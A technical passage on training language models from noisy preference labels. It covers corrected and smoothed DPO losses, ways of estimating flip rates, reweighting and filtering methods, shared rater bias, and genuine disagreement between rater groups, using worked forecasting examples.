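Chowdhury and colleagues tested the smoothed and corrected losses on GPT-2 large (774 million parameters), training it to write favourable film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs. They flipped 40% of the labels and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO scored 0.99 on clean labels and 0.88 on noisy ones. On the noisy labels, the smoothed loss scored 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99. Smoothing did help when they trained a reward model first and then used PPO, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87, while the correction raised it to 0.94. The test was fairly easy because they had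 kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment.

In practice the flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values on a dialogue dataset and got the best results with 10%. A developer could also estimate the rate by having two raters label the same pairs. If each rater mislabels pairs independently at rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. The raters of news summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed 66.9% of the time, which would imply a flip rate of 21%. This estimate is too high if some disagreements reflect different preferences rather than mistakes.

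Reward models often make one kind of error more than another. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) measured a 7-billion-parameter reward model for computer code that approved 53% of faulty programs and rejected 23.3% of correct ones. It therefore rewarded correct programs only 23.7 percentage points more often than faulty ones (76.7% versus 53%), which left the policy little difference to learn from. A single error rate can't describe both kinds of error, so the paper's correction uses a separate rate for each, estimated from held-out examples.

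### Experiments with injected noise

Gao and colleagues used DPO to tune a 770-million-parameter T5 model for summarization and dialogue. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to define the correct labels, then flipped between 5% and 50% of them. In some experiments, every label was equally likely to be flipped. In others, flips were more likely when two outputs had similar scores, or came from random errors added to the scores. At the same flip rate, all three kinds of noise did about the same harm.

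The harm grew faster at higher flip rates, as the sample-size rule suggests. Below 30%, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the tuned model beat the SFT model more than half the time, but with 50% wrong it did worse. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help, and more dropout made the results worse.

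*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares several losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 19,852 preference pairs. The paper's own method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the label is used as given, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it is reversed. RW-DPO lowers the weight of labels that the partly trained policy strongly contradicts. *PLC-DPO* (2026) introduces a related method that estimates whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each method's outputs to those of DPO trained on clean labels, so 50% means equally good.

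| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Smoothed loss | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Corrected loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The corrected loss recovered only part of the lost performance, even though it had the true flip rate. Smoothing gave worse results than ordinary DPO, as expected from the calculation above. However, *CompassDPO* (2026) found that both losses slowed the decline on a safety dataset, though performance still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO show no decline, but they also beat DPO without any added label flips. Some of their advantage may therefore come from errors already in the data, or from an effect unrelated to noise.

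Studies disagree about how much noise is safe when rewards are computed from reference answers and some of those answers are wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that most combinations of model and subject stayed close to their clean-data results with up to 30% of answers wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, and measurable losses with 20% to 30% of answers wrong. Both studies trained language models to reason, whereas the models that tolerated wrong labels under a 0–1 reward were classifiers.

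### Finding and removing wrong labels

Filtering works when mistakes are concentrated in pairs that a developer can identify. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, as measured by the Bradley-Terry probability. A threshold of 80% removed more than half the data but improved results wherever mistakes were more common among close pairs. It didn't help when labels were flipped at random, because the remaining pairs had the same flip rate as before. A threshold of 99% left too little data and made results worse. The filter also used scores from the reward model that defined the correct labels, so a filter used in practice, without those scores, would probably do worse.

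A small model's confidence can be enough to choose which preference labels to train on. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter model labelled preference pairs for training a 1.3-billion-parameter one. Training on only the 30% of pairs where the small model was most confident gave an average score of 70.0 on a measure based on a separate reward model, compared with 66.7 for all its labels and 65.7 for the human labels.

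With only one label per pair, no one can always tell whether the label is a mistake. Suppose 73% of careful raters prefer A, and one rater picks B. That rater may have slipped or may belong to the other 27%. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be reliable or reversed, even someone who knows the true preference probability will misjudge at least 27% of the labels on such a pair. When 95% of careful raters agree, the minimum error falls to 5%.

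In the experiment with the Qwen model, RW-DPO reduced the weight of only 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs, and of 11% to 13% of the clean ones. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than they would have by chance, yet it performed just as well. Finding the flipped pairs is therefore unlikely to explain most of PLC-DPO's gain.

Buying more labels for each pair is a poor use of a training budget. With a 30% flip rate, a majority vote among three raters is still wrong 21.6% of the time. Matching the precision of clean labels then takes 3.1 times as many pairs, or 9.3 times as many labels. Labelling new pairs once takes only 6.25 times as many labels. Repeated labels make more sense for a small test set, where each wrong label distorts the measurement of the final model.

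### Why more data doesn't cure shared bias

Suppose 60% of readers prefer a short caption to a long one, but curators tend to reward length, so only 40% of them choose the short one. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of that 40% is about 5 points. With 10,000, it is half a point, and the developer can be almost certain, wrongly, that readers prefer the long caption. Random label flips, by contrast, can pull a 60% preference towards 50% but not past it, as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

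The way a developer uses outcomes can introduce the same kind of bias. Picking the forecast closer to the outcome favours the median. If a product sells nothing in 60% of weeks and 10 units in the other 40%, a forecast of 0 will usually beat the average of 4, and more weeks of data will only strengthen that preference.

Biases that affect both outputs equally do less harm, because they cancel in a comparison. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 80.8% to 84.6% accuracy on benchmarks when the ratings were systematically shifted, compared with 84.3% when they were not. Biases that favour one output over the other do more harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of longer answers looking more helpful, and suggests evaluations that control for length. Curators could do this for captions by comparing pairs of equal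 length.

Label errors tied to a recognizable kind of pair can do far more damage than random ones. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tuned the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia on labels that a program had flipped according to features such as output length. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate against the SFT model from 87% to 34% on one dialogue dataset, but only from 67% to 60% on another dataset. They also trained a small model to estimate each pair's chance of being flipped from its length features. Including those estimates in the loss kept the win rate on the first dataset at 89% with 10% of labels flipped and at 79% with 40%. This test favoured their method because the program that flipped the labels used the same type of formula as the model that estimated the flips, whereas with real raters nobody knows in advance which features matter.

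Agreement between raters doesn't rule out shared bias, since raters with the same bias agree more often. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared labels from four language models. Replacing the main judge's labels with the others' reversed only 1.2% of the preference pairs. That suggests the choice of judge matters little, but all four could be wrong in the same way about what makes a good legal answer. To find such a bias, a developer needs a check from outside the group, such as actual outcomes or a sample reviewed by experts who didn't label the data.

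### Raters who disagree

Real disagreement can look just like noise. Suppose half the planners at a company manage fresh food and want a forecast of 90 units, because unsold stock spoils. The other half manage medicines and want 130, because running out is serious. Each group scores a forecast as minus the squared distance from its ideal, divided by 800. The fresh-food planners therefore give 90 a score of 0 and 110 a score of −0.5, while the medicine planners give them −2 and −0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 38% of the fresh-food planners and 82% of the medicine planners choose 110 over 90, which is 60% of all planners. By symmetry, 60% also choose 110 over 130.

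A reward model trained on the pooled labels will therefore score 110 highest, although it is neither group's first choice, and as a result fresh food will spoil and medicines will run out. A developer who sees 60% agreement might also assume that 40% of the labels are mistakes and use the corrected loss, which would make the model even more confident in 110.

If both groups were certain of their preferences, the fresh-food planners would pick the lower of any two forecasts between 90 and 130, and the medicine planners would pick the higher. The pooled labels would then be evenly split, so the reward model could learn only from incidental differences between the outputs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format.

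One remedy is to estimate each rater's reliability. *RE-PO* (2025) alternates between estimating which labels are right and how reliable each rater is, so labels from reliable raters count for more. Suppose one rater makes mistakes 10% of the time and two others 30% of the time. If the careful rater picks A and the other two pick B, there is still a 62% chance that A is the better choice, assuming the three err independently. The paper reports better results than ordinary DPO for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human raters. But estimating reliability doesn't help with the planners' forecasts. If fresh-food planners were a minority, the method could rate them as unreliable because their needs differ.

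*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* keeps more of the disagreement by having the reward model predict both an average score and a spread. The spread can distinguish an output that everyone finds acceptable from one that half the raters love and half dislike. The method needs several raters per comparison, and the paper's smallest dataset has about 8,000 comparisons, so its results don't show how well the method would work with a few thousand.

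A narrow task may have too few comparisons for either approach, depending on how many people supplied them. If five planners supplied 3,000 comparisons, each would contribute 600. Even if the correct answers were known, the estimated reliability of a planner who was right 80% of the time would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If 227 people supplied the same 3,000 comparisons, each would contribute about 13, and the standard error would be 11 points.

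For the fresh-food and medicine planners, the simplest solution is to add the product type to the reward model's inputs so that it can learn both preferences. The forecaster must also receive the product type when it is in use. If planners differ only in how they weigh shortages against surpluses, a developer can fit a separate cost ratio for each planner. Fitting a ratio takes only a few consistent answers per planner, whereas a separate reward model for each planner would have only 600 comparisons to learn from.
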